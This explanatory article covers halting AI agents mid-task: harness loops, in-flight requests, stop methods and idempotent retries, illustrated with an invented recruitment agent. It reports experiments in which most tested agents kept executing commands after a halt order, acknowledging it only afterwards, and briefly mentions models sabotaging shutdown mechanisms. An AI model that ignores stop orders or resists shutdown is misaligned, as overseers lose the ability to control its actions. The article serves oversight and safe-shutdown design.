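# What counts as a safe halted state for an AI agent interrupted mid-task

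## What an agent is made of and what a stop can reach

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the next action and other programs carry it out. Besides returning text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent sends emails, edits database records, books meetings and starts other programs, often through a long run of steps that nobody approves individually. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this use of outside tools the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. They also note that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, never defines "agent". The Act regulates "AI systems", which include agents.

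People sometimes have to stop an agent mid-task because it has misread the request or because someone has found a fault in how it works. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, provides in paragraph 4(e) for a stop button or similar means by which overseers can interrupt a system and have it "come to a halt in a safe state". Halting an agent is easier than making sure the resulting state is safe, because the agent works through other systems that keep running after it stops. A mail server with ten emails in its queue, for example, will send them even if the agent that queued them has stopped. To know what a stop leaves behind, one has to know how an agent is built.

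### The parts and the loop

The model at the centre of an agent only takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". To read or change something outside itself, the model writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call.

The harness is the software around the model that runs the agent's loop, passes the model's tool calls to other systems and returns the results. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for all the tools, data and controls that surround a model, but the narrower sense matters more for stopping. The tools are the programs and services that the harness can call, and their effects end up in outside systems such as a calendar, a mail service or a database. An effect is a change in the world outside the agent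 that one of its tool calls has caused or will cause.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how these parts work together in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. Simplified, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The harness puts together a prompt containing its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the whole conversation so far. It sends the prompt to the model, usually over a network.
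2. The model writes a reply, piece by piece. The reply is either a message for the user or a request for one or more tool calls.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs it, or passes it to the service that will.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and returns to step 1.

(Bolin himself uses "turn" for the longer stretch between a user's message and the agent's final answer, which can hold hundreds of tool calls.)

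Codex sends the full history with every request because OpenAI chose to keep each request independent of the last. The model therefore keeps no memory of the task between requests. Any record of what the agent has done is in the harness and the outside systems, so cutting off the model doesn't erase that record or undo the effects of the agent's actions.

In the scheme Anthropic describes, the harness keeps looping as long as the model's replies end in a tool request. It exits the loop on any other ending, such as a finished answer, a refusal or a reply that hit its length limit. Because the harness checks only the model's output, an agent can finish a task normally while a program it started an hour ago is still running.

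How far a stop reaches depends a good deal on where the tools run. The customer's software executes most of them. A smaller set, including web search and a code execution tool, runs on Anthropic's servers in a second loop outside the customer's harness, where one request can set off several searches before anything comes back. Codex has a tool that starts programs on the user's machine, and it confines that tool to a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. Other tools belong to third parties. Bolin points out that tools from outside servers run outside the sandbox and have to supply their own safeguards. The owner of a machine can kill a program on it, but can only send a calendar company's booking service another request and hope that it complies.

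Some agents also create further agents for parts of a job, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies describe in joint guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to keep the agent's execution, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model separate where they can. This is sensible security, but it also means that switching off one may not switch off the other two.

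### Where a stop can fall

A stop order is any instruction or action meant to end an agent's work, from a typed message to a network cutoff. The state it leaves behind depends on when it takes effect.

A stop does the least harm while the model is writing, because the harness has no complete tool call to run yet and the text can break off at any point. The engineering blog tianpan.co calls this the easy half of cancellation, which seems right, with two caveats. First, some harnesses receive a tool call in fragments as the model produces it. AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* warns developers that the fragments may be partial or invalid, so a harness has to discard an unfinished call. Second, the stop order may never reach the tools. The blog describes a user who presses cancel while the model is halfway through writing a call, and the call still goes through.

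Between turns, the harness has received the last result and has not yet sent the next prompt. Because no operation is pending, this is the tidiest place to stop from a programmer's point of view, but it can leave other people with half-finished work, since a real task rarely fits into one tool call. If an agent reserves a room in one call and records the reservation in the next, a stop between the two leaves a reserved room that appears in nobody's records. The same thing can happen within a turn, since a model may request five tool calls at once and the stop may arrive after the third.

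The state is even less clear during a tool call, when the harness has sent a request but has not received a result. Engineers call this an in-flight request. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of a common standard for communication between harnesses and tools, gives the harness a way to withdraw such a request. The server should then stop work, but it may ignore the notice if it does not recognise the request, has already finished, or cannot cancel that kind of request. Because networks take time, the notice can also arrive after the work is done. Even a prompt notice does not force the tool to stop. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* page for Ruby programmers explains that the software will not forcibly end a tool's code, which has to keep checking for a cancellation and then exit by itself.

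The last possibility is a stop that comes after a tool has accepted work to do later. Some jobs take too long for a harness to wait. The Agentic AI Foundation's examples are preparing a report, converting video and migrating a database. For these, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets a server reply at once with a task handle, an identifier the harness can use later to check the job's progress. The loop then treats the tool call as finished, even though the job is unfinished.

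Cancelling such a job takes a different kind of request from the one that cancels an ordinary tool call. The server only has to acknowledge the request and "is not obligated to actually stop the work." The server also decides for each call whether to return a handle, so an operator may not know in advance which calls will leave work running. The extension recommends that harnesses save their handles in durable storage. If a harness keeps them only in memory, they are lost when an operator kills it, and the job continues with no one able to cancel it.

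Many ordinary services behave like this without any special protocol. A mail service, for example, can accept an email now and send it in the evening. Pending work is anything of this kind that the agent started and that can still cause effects after the agent has stopped.

### A recruitment agent, stopped

In an invented example, a company has 40 applicants for a job and hands the first round to an agent. The agent scores each application and emails a rejection to applicants who score badly. For each of the others, it books an interview panel in the company calendar and updates the applicant's record.

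Real recruitment agents do much the same work. Nannini and colleagues list their tasks as screening and ranking candidates, scheduling interviews through a calendar and drafting rejection emails. The invented agent also sends the emails itself, and an opinion piece in Gulf News rightly treats that extra authority as riskier. The example also falls in the area Article 14 covers. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III to the Act, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems meant to filter job applications and evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated ranking tool as an example.

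One afternoon before 18:00, a recruiter finds that the scoring is faulty and stops the agent. The agent was working on several applicants at once, so they are at different stages when the stop order arrives.

- Nos. 1 to 21 are finished. The agent has emailed 14 rejections and arranged 7 interviews.
- For no. 22, the agent has booked the interview panel, but the applicant's record still shows "under review".
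- For no. 23, a booking request has gone out and no reply has come.
- For nos. 24 to 33, the agent has scheduled rejection emails, which will go out at 18:00.
- Nos. 34 to 40 are untouched by the agent itself, but a script that it started (a short program, running separately) is still writing scores for them.

The stop prevents the agent from making any more decisions, so it will not write rejections for applicants from no. 34 onwards. The recruiter's screen may show only "stopped", but at 18:00 ten people will still receive rejections based on scores the company already knows are wrong. The first 21 cases are hardly finished either, since the same faulty scoring sorted those applicants into rejections and interviews.

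### Five kinds of leftover

No. 23 is the in-flight request. The calendar service will book the panel or it won't, regardless of what the agent does now, but the company won't know which. Under the Model Context Protocol's cancellation rules, a harness should ignore any reply that arrives after it has cancelled a request, so it may discard the one message that would have shown whether the panel was booked.

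The script is a running program. It needs no further text from the model and will keep scoring until it reaches no. 40 or somebody ends it. The ten scheduled emails are queued jobs that do nothing until they go out at 18:00, so the company has until then to find them.

No. 22 is a half-finished transaction. A transaction here is a set of changes that make sense only if all of them happen. The term is stricter for databases, which can group several changes and apply either all of them or none. tianpan.co uses it in that sense when describing a stop that leaves a database migration partway through a transaction whose end the agent will never see. In the invented case, the two changes are in separate systems, a calendar and a set of applicant records, and only the agent was going to make them match. The stop itself caused the mismatch, because the record would have matched the calendar if the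 recruiter had pressed the button a few seconds later.

That leaves the 14 rejections, which have already been sent, so there is nothing left to stop. The company can write to the applicants again, but they will still have read the first email.

An item can move from one of these groups to another while people are still deciding how to handle it. For example, the ten queued jobs become sent messages at 18:00. Gulf News describes a similar problem with payments. If an agent has passed a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel it, and the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, has gone through, or can still be stopped. The table therefore describes what is left at the moment of the stop, and what happens to each item if the company only ends the model's output.

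| Leftover | In the example | What ending the model's output does to it |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight requests | The booking request for no. 23 | Nothing. The calendar service accepts or refuses the booking, and its reply may reach nobody. |
| Running programs | The script scoring nos. 34 to 40 | Nothing. The script runs until it finishes or somebody ends it. |
| Queued jobs | The rejection emails for nos. 24 to 33 | Nothing. The mail service sends them at 18:00. |
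| Half-finished transactions | No. 22, with a panel booked and a record still "under review" | Leaves it half done. The agent will not make the missing change. |
| Sent messages | The 14 rejections already emailed | Nothing. The applicants have them, and the agent will send no correction. |

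## How a stop order reaches a running agent

When the recruiter presses stop, the order can go to the model as a message or to the harness as a command. Someone with access to the machine can also kill the process the harness runs in, and someone in IT can take away the agent's passwords or its network connection. The table lists these methods roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Stop method | What it ends | What it leaves | Can the agent still tidy up? |
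|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | Nothing by itself | The whole agent, still running | Yes, if the model does as asked |
| A flag the harness checks between steps | The loop, once the current tool call returns | Half-finished transactions, running programs, queued jobs | Only through clean-up code in the harness |
| Cancelling the running task | The current step, even midway | The same, plus in-flight requests | Only through clean-up code in the harness |
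| Killing the process | The harness and whatever it held only in memory | All outside work, perhaps with no record of it | No, unless the kill comes with a warning |
| Revoking credentials | New requests that need those credentials | A running agent, and work that services have already accepted | Not on those services |
| Cutting the network | All traffic between the agent and the outside | Programs on the agent's own machine, and all work elsewhere | Only on its own machine |
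| Cutting the link to the model | New decisions | A harness that can still reach its tools | Only through clean-up code in the harness |

### Asking the model to stop

The model receives a stop message with its next prompt, and the agent stops only if the model's reply contains no further tool call. The advantage is that the agent keeps all its abilities, so it could finish updating the record of applicant no. 22, cancel the ten scheduled emails and list whatever it could not put right.

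*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard stop message. The server an agent is working on sends it a line of text in a fixed format, with a short explanation. An agent that follows the standard must give up its current operation even if the task is incomplete. It should take only the smallest further step needed to leave things in a safe state, then report what it has done and why it stopped.

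Munirathinam then tested whether agents comply. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini and had to check a server's health. Each agent logged in over SSH, a standard way to run commands on a remote machine. It had to report disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs, which usually took about four commands, and then write a summary.

The halt arrived after the agent's first or second command. In 20 runs, Munirathinam attached it to the output of the agent's own command, where a real server could put it. In another 20, the same text arrived as a message in the conversation. A further 20 agents received no halt, and all of them finished the check.

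None of the 40 agents stopped when they received a halt order. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, nearly all that remained of the job. The channel affected only whether they mentioned the order. All 20 agents that received it in the conversation acknowledged it, but none did when it appeared in the command output. The acknowledgment typically came after the agent had finished the commands and written the summary, and sometimes included an apology.

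Munirathinam concedes that a model that finishes two harmless commands and then reports the halt may be winding down rather than defying the order. For an operator, that difference matters less than how long the job is. If the recruitment agent wound down the same way, it would work through every remaining applicant before stopping. But a four-command task can't show whether a model would continue for that long, and Munirathinam thinks a longer task could change the result in either direction.

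The failure also varied by model. On the same server and task, with the halt in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs and acknowledged the halt in 19. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20. With so few runs the true rates are uncertain, but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (56% to 94% for Gemini, 0% to 17% for GPT-4o-mini). Munirathinam did not repeat the conversation-channel test with Gemini, so the only results for a typed "stop", the case most like the recruiter's, come from the two OpenAI models.

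A separate experiment tested six models on a simulated tool task: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models stopped when asked in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models stopped in 8 of their combined 100. Across the 120 runs, the agents took 195 further actions after being asked to stop.

Most of these models are old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024), and newer models may well respond better. However, Claude Sonnet 5, the most recent of the six, stopped in no more than 5 of its 20 runs. The health check was also read-only, which limits what the experiment can show about safe states. An agent that only looks up disk space leaves nothing behind wherever it stops, so the experiment measured only whether agents stop.

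Munirathinam also tried asking agents not to start. A notice at login told automated visitors that they were not allowed in, and four models that received it turned back in 66 of 80 runs. GPT-4o-mini, which never stopped mid-task on the server, left every time. Munirathinam argues that an agent at login has not yet invested in a task and so loses little by withdrawing, and the paper concludes that requests work less well once an agent has started. Gemini, however, turned back at login in 11 of 20 runs and stopped mid-task in 16 of 20. The samples are too small to make much of that difference, but an operator clearly can't assume that an agent that obeys one kind of request will obey the other.

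Other text in the prompt can outweigh a request too. In a smaller test of the login notice, a statement that the owner had authorised the check led GPT-4o to go ahead in four of five runs. In other researchers' experiments, some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task.

Users often interrupt an agent to change its task rather than end it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests agents on long website tasks while a user adds to the request, revises it or retracts part of it. According to Munirathinam's summary, such interruptions are still hard for strong models to handle. A retraction is close to a partial stop. If the recruiter wrote "keep the interviews, but don't reject anyone", the agent would have to work out which of its earlier steps no longer fit the request, including emails it had already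 scheduled.

### A flag between steps

A more dependable method leaves the model out of the decision. After each tool result, the harness checks whether someone has set a stop flag. If so, it exits the loop instead of sending the model another prompt.

Munirathinam tested a version of this on the same simulated task and the same six models. Code in the harness scanned every tool result for the halt line and ended the loop as soon as one appeared. It stopped all 120 runs with a halt before any further tool actions, and never triggered in 60 runs without one.

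The figure of 28 of 120 measures how models behave when they receive a request. The higher figure is guaranteed by the program's design, because once the code detects the halt line, ordinary program logic ends the loop regardless of what any model replies. Munirathinam therefore presents it as a check on the engineering, showing that the code could handle the way six real models issue tool calls, including several at once.

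A flag still takes effect only when the harness checks it, so a twenty-minute tool call can delay the stop by up to twenty minutes. The flag also stops only work that passes through the loop, so it would not stop the recruitment agent's script or its scheduled emails. The model cannot help clean up, because the harness no longer sends it anything. A person has to do that, or code that a developer wrote beforehand.

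The check can do more than let the agent continue or stop it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a control layer that can intervene at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. At each point, the layer could pause the agent, refer the matter to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, or modify, defer or roll back an action.

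Narrowing the agent's permissions looks the most useful of these for a safe halt. A company could withdraw the recruitment agent's permission to make bookings and send emails but let it keep the permission to cancel them. Tallam measured the component that makes the decisions, which took a few millionths of a second per decision, but left a full trial of the design with live agents to later work.

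### Cancelling the running task

Cancellation doesn't wait for the end of a step. AgentScope, a framework for building agents in Python, lets a developer interrupt an agent at any stage of a model reply or a tool call. Cancelling the Python task that runs the agent raises an error inside it. The agent's code catches the error, unwinds the current step and leaves the conversation in a consistent state, so that the user can carry on with a new message. (Python can deliver the error only where the code pauses to wait for something. A tool that calculates without a break will run until it reaches such a point.)

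If the agent has instead paused to wait for a user's approval or an outside tool, AgentScope drops the wait and writes a result for every outstanding tool call, marking each result as interrupted by the user. Every tool call in the conversation then has a result, as the next prompt requires.

But "interrupted" here means that the agent stopped waiting, and the tool may have kept running. If a harness put that label on the booking request for no. 23, the calendar service might still book the panel, and a model that later resumed from the record could assume the booking was never made. A consistent conversation is a good place to restart from, but it may not match what is on the calendar.

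When a user clicks the stop button on an agent session in Slack, the workplace chat service, Slack stops any message the agent is streaming into the chat and sends the app an *agent_session_stopped* event. The app must stop its work for that conversation, clean up its resources, confirm to the user that work has stopped, and change the session's status, which does not change automatically.

A user could therefore see the text freeze while the app keeps working in the background. A careless developer could also build an agent that still appears busy after it has stopped. If the developer has not subscribed to the notice, the user gets a loading indicator with nothing to click.

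Slack's rule rightly makes the app's developer responsible for cleanup, since only the developer can know what the app has started. But the rule is vague about how far that responsibility goes. Programmers usually take "resources" to mean things like open connections and temporary files, so they might not think of ten rejection emails in another company's mail service.

### Killing the process

An operating system can end a program whether or not the program cooperates. On Linux and similar systems, a gentler method warns the program, which can then save its records and close its connections, or ignore the warning. A harsher method ends the program without warning, and none of the program's own code runs again.

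A forced kill stops the harness from starting another tool call, which is its purpose. The harness also can't record what it was doing, and it loses anything it kept only in memory, such as task handles or a list of finished applicants. Requests it has already sent, programs it has started and work on other companies' servers may all continue after the kill.

A killed process may start again, because companies often set up their servers to restart failed programs automatically. An effective kill therefore has to prevent a relaunch as well. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the security company CrowdStrike describes a product that ends an agent where it runs, blocks it from launching again and cuts its access to the company network.

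These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than noticing harmful behaviour and working out which agent is responsible before it does damage. Security staff then have to prove what the agent did, which is harder if the kill wiped the harness's memory.

### Revoking credentials

A credential proves to a service that a request comes from someone with permission to make it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says an agent's credentials include the keys that programs use to call services, access that a user has granted to an app, SSH keys and sessions that are already logged in. Once these are revoked, the calendar service refuses the agent's requests, even if the company can't find the agent's process or the model would not have followed an instruction to stop.

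Revoking an agent's credentials leaves the agent running, and it may keep trying to act. If it has six credentials and IT revokes five, it can still act through the sixth. Revocation can also take time to work, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer. The NCSC wants credentials to have the shortest viable lifetime, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A token that lasts ten minutes will stop working within that time even if revocation fails.

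Turner also reports that the agency advises giving each agent its own identity. If the recruitment agent had used the recruiter's account, revoking its access would have locked her out when she needed to repair things. The agency also suggests that a proxy, a program between the agent and the services, could add credentials to requests without showing them to the agent. An operator could then block the agent at the proxy instead of revoking keys at several services.

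Services commonly check permission when they accept a job, and some do not check again when they carry it out. The mail service might therefore send the ten rejections at 18:00 from an account that IT disabled at 17:30. The agent would no longer have permission to cancel them.

### Cutting the network or the link to the model

The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an AI agent's activity at once. Turner reports that the agency says stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need controls that rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure their models run on. The NCSC issued this interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised. It intends to replace the advice with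 formal guidance.

These two cuts leave the agent in quite different conditions. Without a network, it can't reach the calendar or the mail service, whatever its model produces. It also can't withdraw a request or receive the reply about no. 23. Programs on its own machine keep running, including any script that writes to local files.

Cutting only the link to the model prevents new decisions, provided the harness cannot switch to another model. The harness can still finish a tool call it has already received and reach outside services. A developer could therefore have it run a fixed clean-up routine, such as one that cancels every job for which it holds a handle. In this respect, cutting the link is milder than killing the process.

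A strong network restriction can make it more necessary to disconnect the model from its tools. The NCSC sets out four levels of network control, and Turner describes the highest as having no external access and a locally hosted model. At that level, the operator has no outside connection to cut and needs a separate way to disconnect the model from the tools, because the agent can keep looping with both running locally.

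### Actions after the button

How much an agent does after someone presses stop depends on its speed and on how long the order takes to work:

new actions after the press ≈ actions per minute × minutes until no new action can start

An agent that makes six tool calls a minute can make about 30 more calls if IT needs five minutes to find and revoke all its credentials. Several agents working at the same time multiply that number. There may be more effects than calls, since one call can schedule ten emails or start a script.

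An agent can also keep making calls before anyone presses stop. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, under which the company should pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. An agent making six calls a minute could make 180 in that time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a related warning that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

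Part of the delay is organisational. Even a kill command that takes one second is slow if the only person allowed to order it is unavailable. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx wants someone to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting", according to comments printed in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

### Sure stops and tidy stops

Broadly, harsher stops are more certain to prevent new actions but leave the agent less able to clean up. A stop message relies on the model to follow it, and a flag relies on the harness to act on it. A forced kill depends on neither, and revoking the agent's access works even if nobody can find the machine it runs on.

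Tidying up also takes actions, so a stop order can block it. Cancelling ten emails, for example, requires at least one new request to the mail service. A stop that blocks every request from the agent blocks that one too, however well the kill switch is engineered.

How much cleanup an agent does before it halts should depend on why someone is stopping it. If an intruder controls the agent, each further action may do harm, so the company should cut its access first and sort out the bookings later. If the problem is the faulty scoring, the agent can be allowed to do more. It can probably still cancel an email correctly, but it should not judge the applicants again, since that judgement is what failed.

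Operators can also combine methods. Munirathinam recommends sending the polite halt first and keeping the harness's own stop as the reliable backup. If operators set a time limit between the two, they can estimate how many more calls the agent could make. At six calls a minute, a 30-second grace period allows about three.

The conflict is much less severe if someone other than the agent can clean up. If a recruiter has her own access to the mail queue, IT can kill the agent outright and she can still cancel the ten rejections before 18:00, provided she knows they are there.

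## Requests already on their way to other systems

When the recruiter stopped the agent, the harness had sent the agent's request to book an interview panel for applicant no. 23 but had not received a reply. Whether the panel is now booked depends on how far the request had got and on what the calendar service does when a caller stops responding.

### One request, step by step

The harness sends the request to the calendar service, which receives it, writes a booking into the calendar, and sends a reply. A stop can happen before, between or after these steps.

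| Where the request is when the stop takes effect | What a cancellation can still do | Is the panel booked? | What the harness has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | The harness drops the request | No | Nothing |
| Sent, still on the network | Prevent the booking, if the service connects the cancellation with the request | Perhaps | Nothing |
| Sent, lost on the way | Nothing | No | Nothing |
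| Received, being carried out | Prevent the booking, if the service notices in time | Perhaps | Nothing |
| Carried out, answer on its way or lost | Nothing | Yes | Nothing |
| Answered | Nothing | The answer settles it | The answer |

A cancellation can even reach the server before the request it is meant to cancel, because the MCP Ruby SDK, a toolkit for building on the Model Context Protocol, can send the two over separate connections. The server may ignore the cancellation, since it refers to a request the server has not yet received, and then carry out the request when it arrives. The calling program gets a "cancelled" error whether or not the server carries out the request.

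The harness can determine whether it sent the request. Once it has, it can't distinguish between the cases in the four middle rows of the table. ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?* explains that a caller that times out can't tell whether the request never arrived or succeeded but the response was lost. Better code in the harness won't help, because the harness has received nothing in either case.

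### The two generals problem

Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no fixed exchange of confirmations removes this kind of doubt. They usually present the proof as a story about two generals camped on opposite sides of a valley held by an enemy. The generals win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by sending messengers across the valley, and the enemy may capture any of them.

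The first general sends "attack at dawn", but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second general therefore sends a confirmation, but cannot be sure that it arrived. If the first general confirms the confirmation, he cannot be sure that this message arrived either.

No plan can guarantee a joint attack if the enemy may capture any messenger. Suppose one could, and take the plan that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message never learns whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. The other general must therefore attack even if it doesn't arrive. But then the plan would work without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest possible. That leaves only a plan with no messages, and generals who exchange no messages can't agree on anything new.

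The proof rules out a guarantee that both sides will coordinate their actions when any message may get lost. A harness can still determine what happened to its request if the calendar service's answer arrives. The service then has no confirmation that its answer got through, but it rarely needs one.

A harness can also repeat its query. If each attempt has a 90% chance of getting an answer, independent of the other attempts, the chance that three all fail is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). More attempts reduce that chance further, but never to zero. However, a stopped agent may be unable to try again because someone has killed the harness or cut its network.

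### Why hanging up need not stop the work

Most stops eventually break the agent's connections. According to tianpan.co's *The Downstream API That Kept Writing After the User Cancelled the Conversation*, a service that is writing data when the connection breaks may detect the break in time to cancel the write. It may detect it only after saving the change, when it tries to send a response. Or it may never detect it, because it has queued the request for later. The outcome depends on the service's design, and the harness can't control it.

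gRPC, a widely used system for calling functions on other machines, does notify the server. Under gRPC's *Cancellation* guide, an explicit cancellation, an expired deadline and a broken connection all count as cancelling the call. But the gRPC library generally can't interrupt the server's own code, which has to check from time to time whether the caller has cancelled. If that code has called further services, those calls need cancelling as well. gRPC does this automatically in Java and Go, while in some other languages the programmer has to do it. A server that doesn't respond to cancellations could go on computing indefinitely, as gRPC's *Cancelling RPCs* points out. (tianpan.co claims that gRPC has no standard way to pass on a cancellation. It has one, but the program at the other end still has to act on it.)

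Database queries raise the same problem. In the PostgreSQL database, a program cancels a running query by opening a second connection and sending a secret key that it received when it first connected. According to the documentation, cancelling "improves the odds" that the query will end early. The cancellation request may arrive too late to have any effect, and the database does not reply to it, so the program can find out only by continuing to wait for the original query's result.

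If the program disappears instead, PostgreSQL will probably finish the change it is working on before it notices. It then rolls back any transaction the program left open, but a change made outside such a transaction may already be permanent. So if someone kills a harness while it is updating an applicant's record, the update may be kept or undone depending on whether a developer wrapped it in a transaction.

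PostgreSQL can check for lost clients while a query runs, but the check is off by default, with its interval set to zero (postgresqlco.nf, *client connection check interval*). In *client_connection_check_interval default value*, Schneider (2026) proposed to the database's developers that the default be two seconds. Operators can already choose that setting, which would help with long queries, but an update to a single record would normally finish before the first check.

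The Model Context Protocol has reversed its rule on lost connections to tools that a harness reaches over the web. Its *Transports* (2025) states that a server should not treat a disconnection as a cancellation, since a connection can fail at any time. Its *Streamable HTTP* (2026) states that a server "must" treat a closed connection as a cancellation and "should" stop work as soon as practical. In such standards, "must" is binding and "should" allows exceptions, so the server has to recognise the cancellation but may have reasons to keep working. As before, it may also ignore some cancellations, such as one for work that it has already finished.

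The new rule is an improvement for anyone who wants to kill an agent. A killed harness can't send a cancellation notice, but its connections will close, and any server that follows the 2026 version now treats a closed connection as a cancellation.

The new rule also makes it harder to learn the outcome. Once the connection closes, the server must not send anything more about the request. Closing the connection is the only way to cancel an ordinary request over the web, so a harness can't cancel and then wait for a report of what happened. Under the older version, a server could keep messages that a harness had missed and replay them when it reconnected, but the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists that feature as removed. A harness that loses its connection and still wants a result must now send a new request with a new identifier. If the calendar had already booked the panel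 for no. 23, the new request may book another.

The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors, works better for this purpose because the receiver must answer the original request even if the caller cancels it. The receiver may decline to cancel, and if the work had already finished, it sends the normal answer. PostgreSQL similarly lets a program cancel a query and keep listening on the connection it used to send the query. Both let the caller try to prevent an effect and still have a chance to find out whether it happened.

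### Asking what happened

The company can check the calendar to find out whether no. 23 succeeded. If a panel is there, the request succeeded, and the company can decide whether to keep the booking. If no panel is there, the company can't conclude that the request failed until it can no longer take effect, because the request may still be on the network or waiting inside the calendar service. The booking could appear a minute after someone checks.

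Checking also requires access. If IT has revoked all the agent's credentials, the harness can't search the calendar or write to it, so a person with a separate account has to check it. Where a service allows it, IT could revoke only the agent's permission to make changes and let it keep read access.

After a stop, someone can check on a request only if they know it may have been sent. tianpan.co recommends that the harness record every tool call before sending it, in a table that survives the harness and holds the request, its identifier, the answer and the final status. A row without an answer then marks a request whose outcome is unknown. If the harness wrote the row only when the answer came back, killing it while it waited would leave no record that it had tried to book anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) says that agent frameworks often fail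 to record which effects they have already released.

### Sending the request again

Sometimes a harness can settle an unknown outcome by repeating the request. That is safe if the request is idempotent, meaning that carrying it out several times has the same result as carrying it out once. "Set the status of no. 23 to 'interview'" is idempotent, but repeating "Add an interview for no. 23" could create a second interview.

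HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, makes this distinction between its types of request, called methods. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) edited the current standard. According to MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, PUT (which stores something at a given address), DELETE and read-only methods are idempotent. POST, which services commonly use to create things such as bookings and payments, is not guaranteed to be. Under the standard, ApyHub explains, a program should not automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless it knows that repeating it is harmless or can tell that the first attempt never took effect.

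Even a harness that follows this rule may not prevent duplicates. Nottingham cautioned in a 2016 draft that applications can't rely on HTTP's rules to prevent automatic repeats of a request. A service that must avoid duplicates has to detect them itself.

An idempotency key is a unique label that a caller attaches to a request and reuses, unchanged, on every retry. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2022) proposed a standard HTTP header for the key, so that callers could safely repeat methods such as POST.

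Suppose the calendar booked a panel for no. 23 on Thursday at 10:00, but its response was lost. Without a key, a retry looks like a new request. The calendar may book a second panel, or it may reject the retry because the first booking has already filled the interviewers' time. A harness that takes the rejection to mean no panel was booked could then book another one for Friday.

With a key, the exchange goes like this:

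1. The harness creates a key, saves it together with the exact request, and sends both.
2. The calendar books the panel and stores the key with its answer. The answer gets lost.
3. The harness sends the same request with the same key.
4. The calendar finds the key, makes no new booking, and returns the stored answer.

If the first request never arrived, the calendar doesn't find the key at step 4, so it books the panel. Either way, the company has one panel, and the harness has a record of it.

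Retrying with the same idempotency key works only if the calendar service supports such keys and still has this one stored. A service that deletes its keys after a day will treat a later retry as a new request. The harness must also have saved the key somewhere that survives a kill. A Model Context Protocol request identifier can't serve as the key, because the protocol requires a new identifier for each retry.

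Ordinary software retries a stored request exactly, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model may write the request afresh. If the wording or details change, a key derived from the original request may no longer match. The harness should therefore resend the saved request without involving the model.

A more basic limitation is that a retry with a key settles an unknown outcome by making sure the action happens. That suits an agent that someone has paused and will soon resume, but it may not suit one that someone has stopped. If the recruiter no longer trusts the scoring that put no. 23 forward for interview, she may not want a panel, and a retry could create one that didn't exist.

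An idempotent cancellation would work better, because it leaves no panel booked whether or not one was booked before. To send it, the harness must identify the booking, but the identifier may have been in the lost response. A service can avoid this problem by letting the harness choose the identifier in advance, such as "panel-23". Even then, the original request could arrive after the cancellation and create the booking.

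### Setting time limits

Under the Model Context Protocol, a harness should set a time limit for every request. If no response arrives in that time, the harness should cancel the request and stop waiting. Progress reports may extend the limit, but there should always be a maximum. This prevents an unresponsive service from delaying a stop forever. But even after a 30-second limit expires, the company won't know what happened to no. 23.

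A time limit is more useful if the receiving service enforces it. Suppose the booking request carried an expiry time of 17:05, and the calendar would not act on it after that. If someone checked at 17:06 and found no panel booked, the company could safely count the request as not done, because it could no longer take effect. The expiry time would also stop the original request from arriving late and making the booking after a cancellation sent at 17:06.

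The service has to check the deadline immediately before it makes the booking, because the deadline could pass while the request waits in a queue. The two systems' clocks also have to agree closely enough. tianpan.co mentions deadlines that services check at each operation as one way to pass a cancellation between systems, but both sides have to build and enforce them.

### Waiting or dropping the connection

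The harness can also send no new requests and wait for responses to those it has already sent. A flag that the harness checks between steps already works this way. For no. 23, the harness would wait perhaps two seconds for the calendar to confirm that it had booked the panel, record the booking and exit.

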